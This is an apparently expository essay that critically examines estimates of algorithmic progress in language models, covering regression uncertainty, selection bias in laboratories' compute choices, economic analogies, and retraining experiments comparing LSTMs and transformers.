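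In the first version, correcting for correlation barely changes the median and widens the interval by only about a month. But when expressed as growth rates, the corrected interval is 1.8 times as wide as the main one, covering 0.60 to 2.87 a year instead of 0.58 to 1.85. In the conference version, the corrected growth-rate interval is 2.6 times as wide, and its upper end is a 256-fold gain a year.

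The corrected fit is also less stable than its interval suggests. The conference version gives the exponent on data as 0.020 (0.041), with a 90% interval of only 0.011 to 0.034. If 0.041 is a standard error, a few of the 100 refits must have had exponents far outside that interval. Fieller's method would give an unbounded interval with this standard error.

In each column, the main estimate has the narrowest interval relative to its lower end. Every check in the conference version also gives a shorter median than the main estimate. Ho and colleagues describe the checks as consistent with their main result, and the intervals overlap. But the checks use mostly the same models, so their agreement shows that the result does not depend much on the choices they vary, and is not independent evidence about the rate.

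### What no interval includes

Resampling reuses the same records, so it cannot reveal an error that they share. If later models have lower losses partly because evaluators changed how they scored them, each resampled data set will contain the same bias. Adding more papers with that bias would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The bias can be larger than the interval. For example, the largest correction for longer contexts would give the first version a doubling time of 21 months, well above the interval's upper end of 14.3 months.

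The bootstrap also treats the sample as a random draw from the population of interest. Its interval applies to models like those in the sample and does not account for how the large undisclosed models from leading companies differ from them. The interval also omits any bias that arises if laboratories choose their compute according to the quality of their algorithms, because that bias would shift every refit in the same direction.

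Combining several formulas accounts only for the differences between them. All 13 in the conference version's chart leave out the irreducible loss and assume that effective parameters, effective data or both grew at a constant rate from 2012 to 2023. If progress came in jumps, or depended on the size of the training run, all 13 could be wrong in the same way. Ho and colleagues chose model 7 after comparing about 90 specifications on the same data. Their interval for model 7 leaves out the uncertainty from that choice, because the refits do not repeat the comparison.

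The refits also treat imputed parameter counts and data sizes as exact. Researchers could include the uncertainty in these values by drawing a new plausible value for each missing entry in every refit. Similarly, they could draw the share of progress due to longer contexts, a known source of drift, from its estimated range of 10% to 60%. This would mostly extend the slow end of the interval. At a share of 60%, the first version's upper end of 14.3 months would become about 36 months.

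## When laboratories choose compute in response to their algorithms

The intervals around the doubling time don't reflect any bias that is the same in every refit, and Whitfill described such a bias in August 2025. Laboratories differ in how good their algorithms are. They can test their algorithms in small experiments before a large training run, and they choose the size of the run based on the results. Models with unusually high compute for their release date may therefore also have unusually good or bad algorithms. The regression relies on these models to estimate the effect of compute on loss.

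### How hidden quality enters the exponent

Once laboratories differ in quality, Whitfill's simplified formula, which has only the data term, becomes

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is the logarithm of a laboratory's efficiency relative to the average laboratory at that date. No paper reports ε, so the regression fits the formula without its last term.

Suppose two laboratories publish in the same year, one trains on ten times as much text as the other, and the true exponent on data is 0.04. If their algorithms are equally good, the log of the loss is 0.092 lower for the model trained on more text, and the regression recovers 0.04. If the laboratory with more text also gets twice as much out of each token, the difference is 0.120. The regression attributes the whole difference to the extra text and estimates an exponent of 0.052. If that laboratory gets only half as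 much out of each token, the estimate is 0.028.

An exponent that is too high makes algorithmic progress look too slow, and one that is too low makes it look too fast. Whitfill's theorem gives the size of the error in a large sample:

estimated rate − true rate = −(g_D + m) × c / (V + c)

Here g_D is the true yearly growth of effective data due to better algorithms, m is the yearly growth of log data set size, V is the variance of log data set size around its trend, and c is the covariance between log data set size and ε. The estimated rate is too low if laboratories with better algorithms train on more data (c is positive) and too high if they train on less (c is negative).

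The theorem assumes that data sets have grown, that more data lowers loss, that algorithms have improved, and that c is greater than −V. At c = −V, laboratories would offset every difference in quality with an equal and opposite difference in data. This could happen if they all trained until they reached the loss expected of a new model that year. Among models of the same date, those trained on more data would then not have lower loss, and the estimated exponent would be zero.

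The formula can be rearranged into a simpler one:

(estimated rate + m) × estimated exponent = (true rate + m) × true exponent

Both sides equal the yearly fall in log loss along the trend. The regression estimates this fall correctly because ε is unrelated to date. Selection only changes how the regression divides the fall between data and algorithms, which is the same division that collinearity makes imprecise.

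### Reasons for each sign

Whitfill finds it hard to know whether the link is positive or negative. It could be positive because strong data-engineering teams usually come with algorithmic know-how, so the firms with the largest data sets also tend to have the best algorithms. Similarly, Levinsohn and Petrin (2000) note in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables* that an ordinary firm may respond to a large positive productivity shock by using more inputs.

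The link between algorithm quality and compute could also be negative, because a laboratory with better algorithms needs less scale. Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best product. If Anthropic's algorithms were so much better that it could win with a modest data set, and it cared only about having the leading model, it would have no reason to train on more data.

Selection for publication probably strengthens the negative link between model size and algorithm quality in Ho and colleagues' sample. An academic group that trained a small model in 2022 needed something other than size to justify a paper, often a design that did well for its size. A company could publish a very large model even if its methods were ordinary. Small models with ordinary algorithms would then be scarce in the literature, which makes small models look better than they typically are. Olley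 and Pakes (1996) faced a comparable problem in *The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry*, because many firms entered and left the industry during the period they studied.

### The simulation

Whitfill checked the theorem by simulation, using the actual release dates and data set sizes from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set the true exponent to 0.37 and the true rate of progress to 0.45 a year, about half their estimate. He gave each model a random ε and varied its correlation with log data set size. For each correlation, he fitted the formula 1,000 times, leaving out ε.

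| Correlation between ε and log data set size | Estimated rate per year | Doubling time of effective data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.165 | 50 months |
| 0 (the true rate) | 0.45 | 18 months |
| −0.5 | 0.93 | 9 months |

Whitfill calls these rates 45%, 16.5% and 93% a year. They are logarithmic, so 0.45 means effective data grows by 57% a year. The last row shows that moderate negative selection could make an 18-month doubling time look close to the published figure.

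He warns against taking the exact magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on the distribution of ε, especially its variance. He set the standard deviation of ε to half the average progress since the reference year, which implies large differences between laboratories. If the average model came out seven years after the reference year, a laboratory one standard deviation above the average would be 3.5 years ahead of the field and get almost five times as much out of the same text. With half that standard deviation, the theorem gives rates of about 0.29 and 0.66 instead of 0.165 and 0.93.

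The true exponent of 0.37 does not affect these rates, because the theorem's formula for the error does not contain it. The simulation therefore shows what a given amount of selection would do, but provides no evidence about how much selection there was.

### The ninefold claim

Whitfill gauges the amount of selection by comparing two estimates of β, the exponent on data. He puts it at around 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, where selection cannot occur, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is β_year divided by β, he concludes as a first pass that the regression overstates progress by a factor of about nine. In footnotes he adds that the exponents could differ for many reasons other than selection, and that Ho and colleagues have their own explanation.

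The ninefold figure is inconsistent with his theorem. Dividing by a larger exponent corrects β but leaves β_year as it was, although selection biases both. Whitfill does not put his two exponents into his own formula, but the calculation is short. Ho and colleagues' first version has an estimated rate for data of 0.9 a year, so

(0.9 + m) × 0.04 = (true rate + m) × 0.37

If data sets had not grown, m would be zero, the true rate would be 0.097, and progress would be overstated ninefold. If m is above 0.11, meaning that data sets grow by more than 12% a year, the true rate is negative. The conference version's coefficients give the same threshold.

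Data sets grew much faster than that. Whitfill used the real dates and sizes in his simulation, so its results imply a value for m. The 16.5% and 93% figures are both consistent with a true rate of 0.45 only if m is about 0.95, which means that data sets in the sample grew about 2.6-fold a year. If the ninefold claim were correct, this m would imply a true rate of −0.75 a year, so data efficiency would have fallen by more than half every year. That contradicts the theorem's assumption that algorithms improved.

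This explanation also requires an implausible amount of selection. For selection to lower the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, laboratories that trained on ten times the usual amount of data would need algorithms that, on average, used it about eight times less efficiently.

The table repeats the calculation with other values for the true exponent, always with m = 0.95. The last two are illustrative.

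| True exponent on data | Source | True rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Refit of the Chinchilla experiments | −0.75 |
| 0.285 | Original fit of the Chinchilla experiments | −0.69 |
| 0.095 | Kaplan and colleagues | −0.17 |
| 0.06 | Illustrative | 0.28 (doubling in 29 months) |
| 0.05 | Illustrative | 0.53 (doubling in 16 months) |

The first two rows come from the same experiments, in which Hoffmann and colleagues (*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, 2022) trained over 400 models. Whitfill attributes 0.37 both to them and to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024), but Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit gave 0.2849. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the data points from a chart, refitted the law and got 0.3658. They trace part of the discrepancy to the original optimizer, which stopped before converging.

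The third row matches Whitfill's simplified formula more closely. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted pure power laws with no floor. The exponents, as given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), are 0.095 for data and 0.076 for parameters. The parameter exponent is close to the regression's 0.068. The data exponent is well above the regression's 0.040 and outside its interval of 0.023 to 0.062, so the estimates still disagree on the data term, which contains nearly all the measured progress.

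Selection could explain only part of even this smaller gap. With m at 0.95, the true rate falls to zero when the true exponent is about 0.078, just under twice the estimate. If algorithms improved at all, the rest of the gap must have other causes. Whitfill's concern is still serious without the ninefold claim, because the table shows that a true exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.04 would nearly double the doubling time of effective data.

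### Other reasons for the gap between exponents

The main reason is that the exponent of 0.37 applies only to loss above the irreducible floor, which the regression leaves out. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' refit,

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 2.5 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens has a predicted loss of 2.33 nats, of which the data term makes up 0.25. The exponent of total loss with respect to data is therefore 0.3658 × 0.25/2.33, or 0.04. The table shows the same calculation for other model sizes, all with 20 tokens per parameter.

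| Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss (nats) | Exponent of total loss on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.99 | 0.072 |
| 50 billion | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.33 | 0.040 |
| 180 billion | 10²² | 2.14 | 0.027 |

The second row's value of 0.040 matches the regression's exponent partly by coincidence. That exponent applies to the data term, which makes up about half of the predicted loss, so the comparable figure for total loss is about 0.02. Compared on total loss, the gap is between threefold and fourfold in the first row, about twofold in the second, and small in the third.

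Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of their data. In their chart, their law and those of Hoffmann and Kaplan have similar slopes between about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and 10²² FLOP, where most of the models lie, but diverge strongly outside that range. The calculation above supports their explanation for the upper part of the range. It supports it less for the smallest models, where a law with an exponent of 0.37 is much steeper than the regression. However, Hoffmann and colleagues trained nothing on fewer than five billion tokens, so their law may not hold there.

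Counting training data as tokens seen, as the experiments do, does not remove the gap between the exponents. When Ho and colleagues counted data this way, the fitted exponent on data fell to 0.024. Random errors in recorded data sizes would also lower the exponent, as would mixing older recurrent networks with transformers. Because the gap has several possible causes, its size is not a measure of selection.

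### The same problem in economics

Economists estimate production functions, which relate a firm's output to its labour, capital and materials. They call the part of output that these inputs don't explain productivity. For language models, training data and parameters correspond to the inputs, and algorithmic quality corresponds to productivity. Marschak and Andrews pointed out in 1944 that ordinary regression gives biased coefficients because firms choose inputs partly in response to their own productivity, which the economist cannot observe.

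Levinsohn and Petrin's work suggests a complication for Whitfill's theorem, which covers one input. They explain that with many inputs it is generally impossible to determine the direction of the biases. In their main example, labour and capital are correlated, and labour responds much more strongly to productivity than capital does. Regression then tends to overestimate the effect of labour and underestimate the effect of capital, even though more productive firms use more of both.

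The same could happen with parameters and data. Suppose that, after removing the trend over time, log parameters and log data each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.7, and quality has a covariance of 0.3 with log parameters and 0.1 with log data. A regression that omits quality adds 45% of quality's effect to the parameter coefficient and subtracts 22% of it from the data coefficient. A low exponent on data may therefore mean that better laboratories scale up their models faster than their data sets, rather than that they use less data.

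### Comparisons within a firm or a paper

One remedy is to compare a firm only with itself, so that its productivity cancels out if it stays constant. Levinsohn and Petrin note that this requires some component of productivity to be fixed over time, but laboratories' algorithms change from year to year. Comparing models within one paper is safer, because they usually share a design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* takes a similar approach in its main analysis, estimating the effect of compute within families that share a training recipe.

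Ho and colleagues' check for correlation within papers treats the error shared by a paper's models as noise unrelated to their size, which is the assumption that Whitfill disputes. Giving each paper its own constant would drop that assumption, but the sample has at most three models per paper, often trained on the same text, so it would then provide little information about the exponent on data. Griliches and Mairesse, in *Production Functions*, describe how economists who tried to avoid the problem in this way moved to "thinner and thinner slices of data" and made other problems worse.

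### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes how much of an input a firm uses but has no other connection to its productivity. Whitfill suggests finding one that shifts compute without affecting the quality of algorithms. The regression would then use only the variation in compute that the instrument explains.

Economists have tried input prices as instruments, but falling chip prices affect all laboratories and are hard to separate from release date. The instrument has to differ between laboratories at the same date. Export limits on advanced chips affect some laboratories more than others, but they are not valid instruments because a laboratory that is short of chips has a strong reason to improve its algorithms. Grants of computing time also differ between groups, but reviewers presumably favour groups with good ideas. Levinsohn and Petrin observe that valid instruments are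 usually weak, meaning that they explain little of the variation in inputs. Weak instruments magnify other flaws in the data.

### Proxies for productivity

Olley and Pakes inferred firms' productivity from an observable decision, how much to invest. They assumed that, among firms with the same capital, more productive firms invest more. Investment and capital together then determine productivity, so a flexible function of the two can stand in for it in the regression. They estimated the effect of labour from differences in labour that investment and capital do not explain. To estimate the effect of capital, they assumed that a firm's capital stock adjusts too slowly to respond to the latest surprise in its productivity. They report coefficients that are markedly different from those of traditional methods and more plausible.

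Levinsohn and Petrin replaced investment with intermediate inputs, such as electricity and materials, as the proxy for productivity. Over half of the firms in their Chilean data reported no investment, so investment could not serve as a proxy for those firms, but almost every firm buys materials.

The assumption about slow adjustment might suit large laboratories, which order chips long before they know how good next year's algorithms will be. A proxy for algorithm quality is harder to find. Spending on experiments or researchers might rise with quality, but few papers report either, and most groups in the sample appear too rarely to follow over time. Whitfill also considers that good algorithms could lead laboratories either to scale up or to see no need to. If laboratories differ in this way, the same spending could indicate either high or low quality.

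Funding is a further difficulty, because a laboratory can spend more when investors are enthusiastic, regardless of how good its algorithms are. *Production function estimation using subjective expectations data* (2024) warns that any unobserved factor that disturbs the relationship between productivity and the proxy threatens proxy methods. Doraszelski (2025), in *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation*, simulated demand shocks that move together with productivity. The traditional proxy method had a large bias, which a more general version nearly eliminated.

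### Random assignment

Random assignment removes the link between inputs and productivity. *Misallocation in Firm Production* (Donaldson, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2026) uses lotteries for public contracts, which an earlier version, coauthored with Carrillo, describes as construction work in Ecuador. Winning a contract leads a firm to use more inputs for a reason unrelated to its productivity, so comparing winners with losers shows what the extra inputs produce.

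Scaling experiments such as Hoffmann and colleagues' largely avoid this problem because the team sets the sizes of its training runs in advance, but each experiment covers only one model design and one kind of text. Whitfill proposes experiments that assign either compute or algorithms at random, which would cover a wider range.

A lottery for time on a shared academic cluster would come closest to the Ecuadorian contracts. Each group would submit a finished training recipe, and the draw would decide which groups could train theirs at ten times the size. The organisers would have to record the losers' models too, including unpublished ones, or the sample of small models would again depend on which were published. They would also have to limit the extra compute to the final run, since a group that could use it for experiments would soon have a better algorithm as well.

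## Checking the estimate against matched models and retraining experiments

In a regression on published models, researchers have to infer the effect of compute from training runs whose sizes the laboratories chose. They can avoid this inference by comparing the compute used by an earlier model with that used by later models that reach the same loss, or by training old and new designs under the same conditions.

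### Matching later models to an earlier one

In direct matching, researchers choose a reference model, collect later models with about the same loss, and divide each model's training compute by the reference model's. They then fit a line to the logarithm of that ratio against release date, and the slope gives the halving time. This calculation needs no scaling law, so it doesn't require dividing by a small, uncertain exponent.

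In the first version of their paper, Ho and colleagues compared the compute needed to match the loss of Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, a large DeepMind model from 2021. They write that matching such models took 5-fold to 100-fold less compute "per year" by 2023, which would mean halving times of two to five months. If the saving is instead the total over the four years from 2019 to 2023, the halving time is 7 to 21 months. That is closer to the 6 to 15 months they report, so "per year" is probably a mistake.

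The last two columns of the table, calculated from their figures, show how much extra compute it would take to move a model from the worst loss that counts as a match to the best, if total loss falls as compute to the power of −0.05 or −0.025. The first version's regression implies the lower exponent.

| Reference model | Losses that count as a match (nats) | Halving time | Yearly gain | Compute across the range, exponent 0.05 | Compute across the range, exponent 0.025 |
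|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2.87 to 3.06 | 14.9 months | 1.7-fold | 3.6-fold | 13-fold |
| GPT-2 | 2.79 to 2.93 | 5.9 months | 4.1-fold | 2.7-fold | 7-fold |
| Gopher | 1.87 to 2.32 | 6.9 months | 3.3-fold | 75-fold | 5,600-fold |

The matched models are only loosely matched, because small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. The problem is worst for Gopher, which came out at the end of 2021. The data end in 2023, so a 6.9-month halving time implies about an 11-fold saving, much less than the increase in compute needed to go from the highest to the lowest loss in the matching range. If the later models in that range had somewhat higher losses than Gopher, much of the apparent saving would not be real.

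The halving times measured from Megatron-LM and GPT-2 differ by a factor of 2.5, although both models date from 2019. Their loss ranges overlap, so the target level of performance cannot explain much of the difference. The more likely cause is how much compute each reference model used to reach its loss. Suppose two 2019 models reached the same loss, one with 10²¹ FLOP and one with 10²⁰, and a 2022 model reached it with 10¹⁹. Compute fell 100-fold in three years relative to the larger run, halving every 5.4 months, but only tenfold relative to the smaller run, halving every 10.8 months. An inefficient reference model therefore makes later progress look faster, and GPT-2, whose training text left out Wikipedia, probably had a poor WikiText loss for its compute.

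In the conference version, Ho and colleagues give 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and 16.6 months for ALiBi, both longer than that version's regression estimate of 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3 months). The Megatron-LM figure is just above this interval and the ALiBi figure is well above it, but both are inside the interval of about 2 to 22 months for several formulas.

Ho and colleagues do not rely on direct matching, because the answer depends on the reference model and few later models have both a suitable loss and a known training compute. They cite it as a sign that their main result is robust, but the support is weak because the matched models come from the same data and share its scoring problems. Direct matching is better evidence against the fast end of the interval, since a two-month doubling time would mean a 64-fold gain every year and no reference model gives more than about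 4-fold.

### Retraining under the same conditions

Researchers who retrain models choose the text, the tokenizer and the size of each run, so scoring cannot drift over time and laboratories' choices of compute cannot bias the comparison. Hernandez and Brown used this method to measure a 44-fold efficiency gain for image classifiers between 2012 and 2019. But they measured it at AlexNet's level of accuracy, which was an easy target by 2019. The main question for any retraining experiment is whether a gain measured at an easy target also holds at a hard one.

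*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports the most thorough attempt to answer this question for language models. A team at MIT trained small transformers and LSTMs on C4, a large collection of web text, using GPT-2's tokenizer for every model. They started from a modern transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler one, then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

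| Component | What it does | Older choice | Newer choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Transforms the output of each unit | GeLU | SwiGLU | Small |
| Positional encoding | Represents the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal | Rotary | Small |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the parameter adjustments during training | Inverse square root | Cosine | Negligible |
| Normalisation | Rescales the numbers that pass between layers | Layer normalisation after each block | RMSNorm before each block | Larger, but under 2-fold |
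| Optimiser | Turns errors into parameter adjustments | SGD | Adam | Larger, but under 2-fold |

The team then combined the changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Some of the changes probably solve the same problem. For example, a better optimiser and better normalisation both make training more stable, so a model that has one gains less from the other. Multiplying published gains for individual inventions may therefore overestimate their combined effect.

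The 7.9-fold gain applies at a loss of 5.3 nats (a perplexity of 200), roughly what a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP, so these are very weak models. The team did not test mixture-of-experts designs, tokenizers or better training text. From other studies, they estimated gains of 2-fold from mixture-of-experts designs, 1.68-fold from tokenizers and at most 3-fold from better text. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 80-fold, though interactions between the changes would probably make the true figure smaller. Even 80-fold is far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolate from their regression.

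### Scaling LSTMs and transformers

The team attributes the gap to some gains growing with compute. To test this, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate for each design at several sizes, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 nats, and fitted a power law to the best results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards. The remaining loss scaled as compute to the power of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs.

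That small difference has a large effect. If a transformer gets k times as much compute, its loss above the floor falls by a factor of k^0.093. An LSTM needs k^(0.093/0.067), or k^1.39, times as much compute for the same fall. The transformer's advantage therefore grows by a factor of k^0.39, which is 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. The measured gaps fit this rule. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4 nats.

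The advantages of the other changes, by contrast, stayed about constant as the models grew. A transformer with four of its components reverted to their older versions (all those in the table except the optimiser) had nearly the same exponent as the modern one, and so did a transformer trained with SGD instead of Adam.

The LSTM result depends on how well the team trained the LSTMs. They used one layer because it beat two at both the smallest and largest sizes, and they turned off dropout, a technique that prevents overfitting on small data sets, because this lowered one model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 nats. However, training signals travelled back through only 32 tokens of text in the LSTMs, while the transformers learned from sequences of 128 tokens. This may have held the LSTMs back. Sequences of 128 tokens are also short by modern standards, and Ho and colleagues point out that transformers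 may gain more than recurrent networks from long contexts. The first effect would make the transformers look better by comparison and the second would make them look worse, and nobody has measured the net effect in this setup.

Other evidence is mixed. The team cites a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol that found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs on speech data, and two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found little difference between architectures. Ho and colleagues' regression gives some support for a difference, since on the corrected data the formula with separate exponents for transformers predicted held-out models better than model 7 did.

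### Rebalancing parameters and data

Another gain that depends on scale came from a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on parameters. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and training tokens should grow about equally. The MIT team estimated the value of this change with algebra instead of experiments. They assumed Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law was correct and calculated how much compute a developer wasted by following the 2020 recommendation. This gave an estimated gain of 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

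Ho and colleagues had done a similar calculation, which gave a 1.75-fold gain for models the size of GPT-2 and a 4-fold gain for Google's PaLM. The two calculations differ widely at larger scales. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and about 1.44 training tokens per parameter, so its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The MIT formula gives a 26-fold gain at that compute.

The formula would greatly overstate the gain for the largest models because it applies the 2020 recommendation literally, and their developers did not follow it that closely. For a run of PaLM's size, it assumes 2.3 trillion parameters and only 180 billion tokens, far more parameters per token than PaLM had. Putting PaLM's real proportions into the same scaling law gives a 3.6-fold gain, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The problem is small at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where a model with GPT-3's proportions, 1.7 tokens per parameter,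 would gain 2.6-fold instead of 3.7-fold.

### Extrapolating to 2023

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* combined these pieces to estimate the total gain at the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. The first version appeared in November 2025, and a later revision halved the estimate.

| Source of the gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 725-fold | 352-fold |
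| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6-fold | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 6,930-fold | 3,360-fold |
| Transformer's share of the total, on a logarithmic scale | 74% | 72% |

The third row includes other studies' 2-fold estimate for mixture-of-experts designs. That leaves about 1.3-fold for everything the team tested inside the transformer. The transformer itself accounts for most of the total and for all of the difference between the versions.

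Nearly all of the transformer's gain comes from extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, so training it took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The first version puts typical compute in 2023 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times as much. The experiments also hardly overlap with the regression's data, since the middle 80% of the models in that data used at least 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

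Over a range this wide, small errors in an exponent have a large effect. In the table, only the LSTM's exponent varies. The transformer's exponent stays at 0.093, and its advantage at the edge of the tested range is also fixed.

| LSTM exponent | Growth in the transformer's advantage beyond the tested range | Total gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 250-fold | 11,600-fold |
| 0.067 (measured) | 74-fold | 3,360-fold |
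| 0.072 | 25-fold | 1,150-fold |
| 0.093 (same as the transformer) | None | 46-fold |

A change of 0.005 in the LSTM's exponent changes the total by roughly a factor of three. The revised version reports that the transformer and the rebalancing account for most of the total on a log scale across the range the team tested, so their ranking is more certain than the size of the total.

The total also depends on which model's compute represents 2023. The team used the trend for notable models, whose compute grew 4.1-fold a year, rather than the steeper trend for the best models of each date. Ho and colleagues put the largest runs at about 10²⁵ FLOP. At that scale, the same exponents would increase the transformer's advantage another 13-fold and bring the total to about 44,000-fold, even without a larger gain from rebalancing. This choice therefore partly determines whether the total from the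 experiments is below or above the regression's 22,000-fold.

### Gains from scale that appear as gains over time

The transformer's advantage grows with training compute, so it can look like progress over time as laboratories train larger models. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the advantage rises by about 73% a year under the revised exponents, compared with 63% under those in the first version.

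The share of this rise that a regression would assign to release date depends on the exponent it uses for both designs. The following results apply the simplified formula, with compute and date as its only variables, to the loss above the floor. If the shared exponent equals the LSTM's 0.067, all of the rise is assigned to date, and transformers seem to become 73% more efficient every year. If the exponent is 0.08, halfway between the two designs, the apparent gain is 26% a year. If it equals the transformer's 0.093, none of the rise is assigned to date.

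Even the highest of these figures is equivalent to a doubling time of 15 months, so this kind of error cannot produce an eight-month doubling time by itself. The error also partly cancels, because the halfway exponent overstates how much an LSTM improves with more compute, which makes efficiency seem to fall during the years when most models were recurrent networks.

The switch to transformers produced a gain separate from this growth. The team estimates the advantage at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. Sanderson and colleagues, whom the team cites, estimated in 2025 that it was 20-fold to 50-fold for runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP. Both estimates are well above the regression's 7-fold to 10-fold. The regression's steady date trend probably includes part of the transformer's contribution, because adoption of the transformer coincided with several years of other changes.

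The team argues more broadly that when gains depend on scale, there is no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate changes with the older design chosen for comparison. Forecasting how much better next year's methods will be requires a comparison with today's transformers, because a large gain over LSTMs does not guarantee any gain over transformers.

Small experiments can miss gains that appear only at larger scales. A new design with a steeper curve could look useless, or worse than the old one, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and still be far better at 10²³. This also limits retraining as a check on the regression. Most of the changes the team tested had constant gains over the sizes they could train, but these experiments would miss a change that only begins to help at 10²⁰ FLOP.

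### How far the totals disagree

The team found that its first total, 6,930-fold, was about a third of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold. The MIT total runs from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues started their extrapolation in 2014, so yearly rates allow a fairer comparison. The last row adds the estimates for tokenizers (1.68-fold) and better text (3-fold), which the team thought too uncertain to include.

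| Estimate | Total gain | Years | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, several formulas | 22,000-fold | 9 | 3.0-fold | 7.5 months |
| Experiments, first version | 6,930-fold | 11 | 2.2-fold | 10.3 months |
| Experiments, revised version | 3,360-fold | 11 | 2.1-fold | 11.3 months |
| Revised version plus tokenizers and text | 17,000-fold | 11 | 2.4-fold | 9.4 months |

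The experimental rates are all slower than the regression's, but they lie well inside its published intervals of 5 to 14 months and 2 to 22 months, so the totals do not conflict given the regression's uncertainty. This agreement does not strongly confirm the regression's estimate, because the wider interval is consistent with any total above about 30-fold over nine years.

The experimental total understates overall progress since 2012. Its baseline is an LSTM with settings from 2017, the Adam optimiser and GPT-2's tokenizer. This is better than anything researchers could have trained in 2012, so the total leaves out whatever they learned about recurrent networks in between. Because it counts operations, it also leaves out methods that save time instead of arithmetic, such as FlashAttention, and methods that mainly keep large training runs from failing. However, a poorly tuned LSTM would make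 the total too high, and the team warns that better LSTM settings at every size could change even the exponents.

The disagreement is larger in the range of compute that the regression's data cover, the middle of which is about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, the revised exponents give a transformer advantage about one-eighth as large as at 2023 compute, and rebalancing improves efficiency only about 1.1-fold. The experimental total drops to roughly 130-fold, or one doubling every 19 months over eleven years. Adding the estimates for tokenizers and text shortens the doubling time to about 14 months, which is still much longer than the regression's estimate of eight months for models of that size.

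## Estimates on newer models and broader measures of capability

The regression data and the retraining experiments stop in 2023. Since then developers have relied more on post-training, the stage after pretraining in which they fine-tune a model on example answers or human ratings, or reward it for correct solutions. This stage produced reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering. Post-training can greatly improve a model's mathematics without making it better at predicting Wikipedia articles, so perplexity does not reflect most of the gain. Developers of leading models also rarely publish scores on the old perplexity benchmarks.

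Better-chosen training text causes a similar problem. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), guesses that Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, knows more about obscure forum posts and internet spam than Qwen3, a much stronger Alibaba model from 2025. Unlike a test of useful skills, a perplexity test on random web pages would reward that knowledge.

Researchers have therefore turned to indices that combine many benchmarks and to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Both measures include gains from post-training, but the recorded compute usually covers only pretraining because few developers publish the rest. Suppose a new model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain and another 2 × 10²³ to post-train, and matches an older model that took 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting only the new model's pretraining gives a tenfold saving in compute, but the real saving is 8.3-fold. Training records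 also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use each time they answer.

### An index built from many benchmarks

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test, and strong ones all score near the top on an easy test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* joins 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assumes that

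score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b at 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers fixed both with one benchmark, a common-sense test called WinoGrande.

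GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). A single number can't show how models specialise. For example, Anthropic's Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than the index predicts and worse on one that uses images. Developers might also tune their models to popular tests, but estimated capabilities were only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading developers report than on those they don't. That difference is less than three months of progress and is not statistically significant.

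To estimate efficiency, the paper relates capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). The formula uses the same k for every model, which rules out gains that depend on scale. The researchers had too little data to test this assumption.

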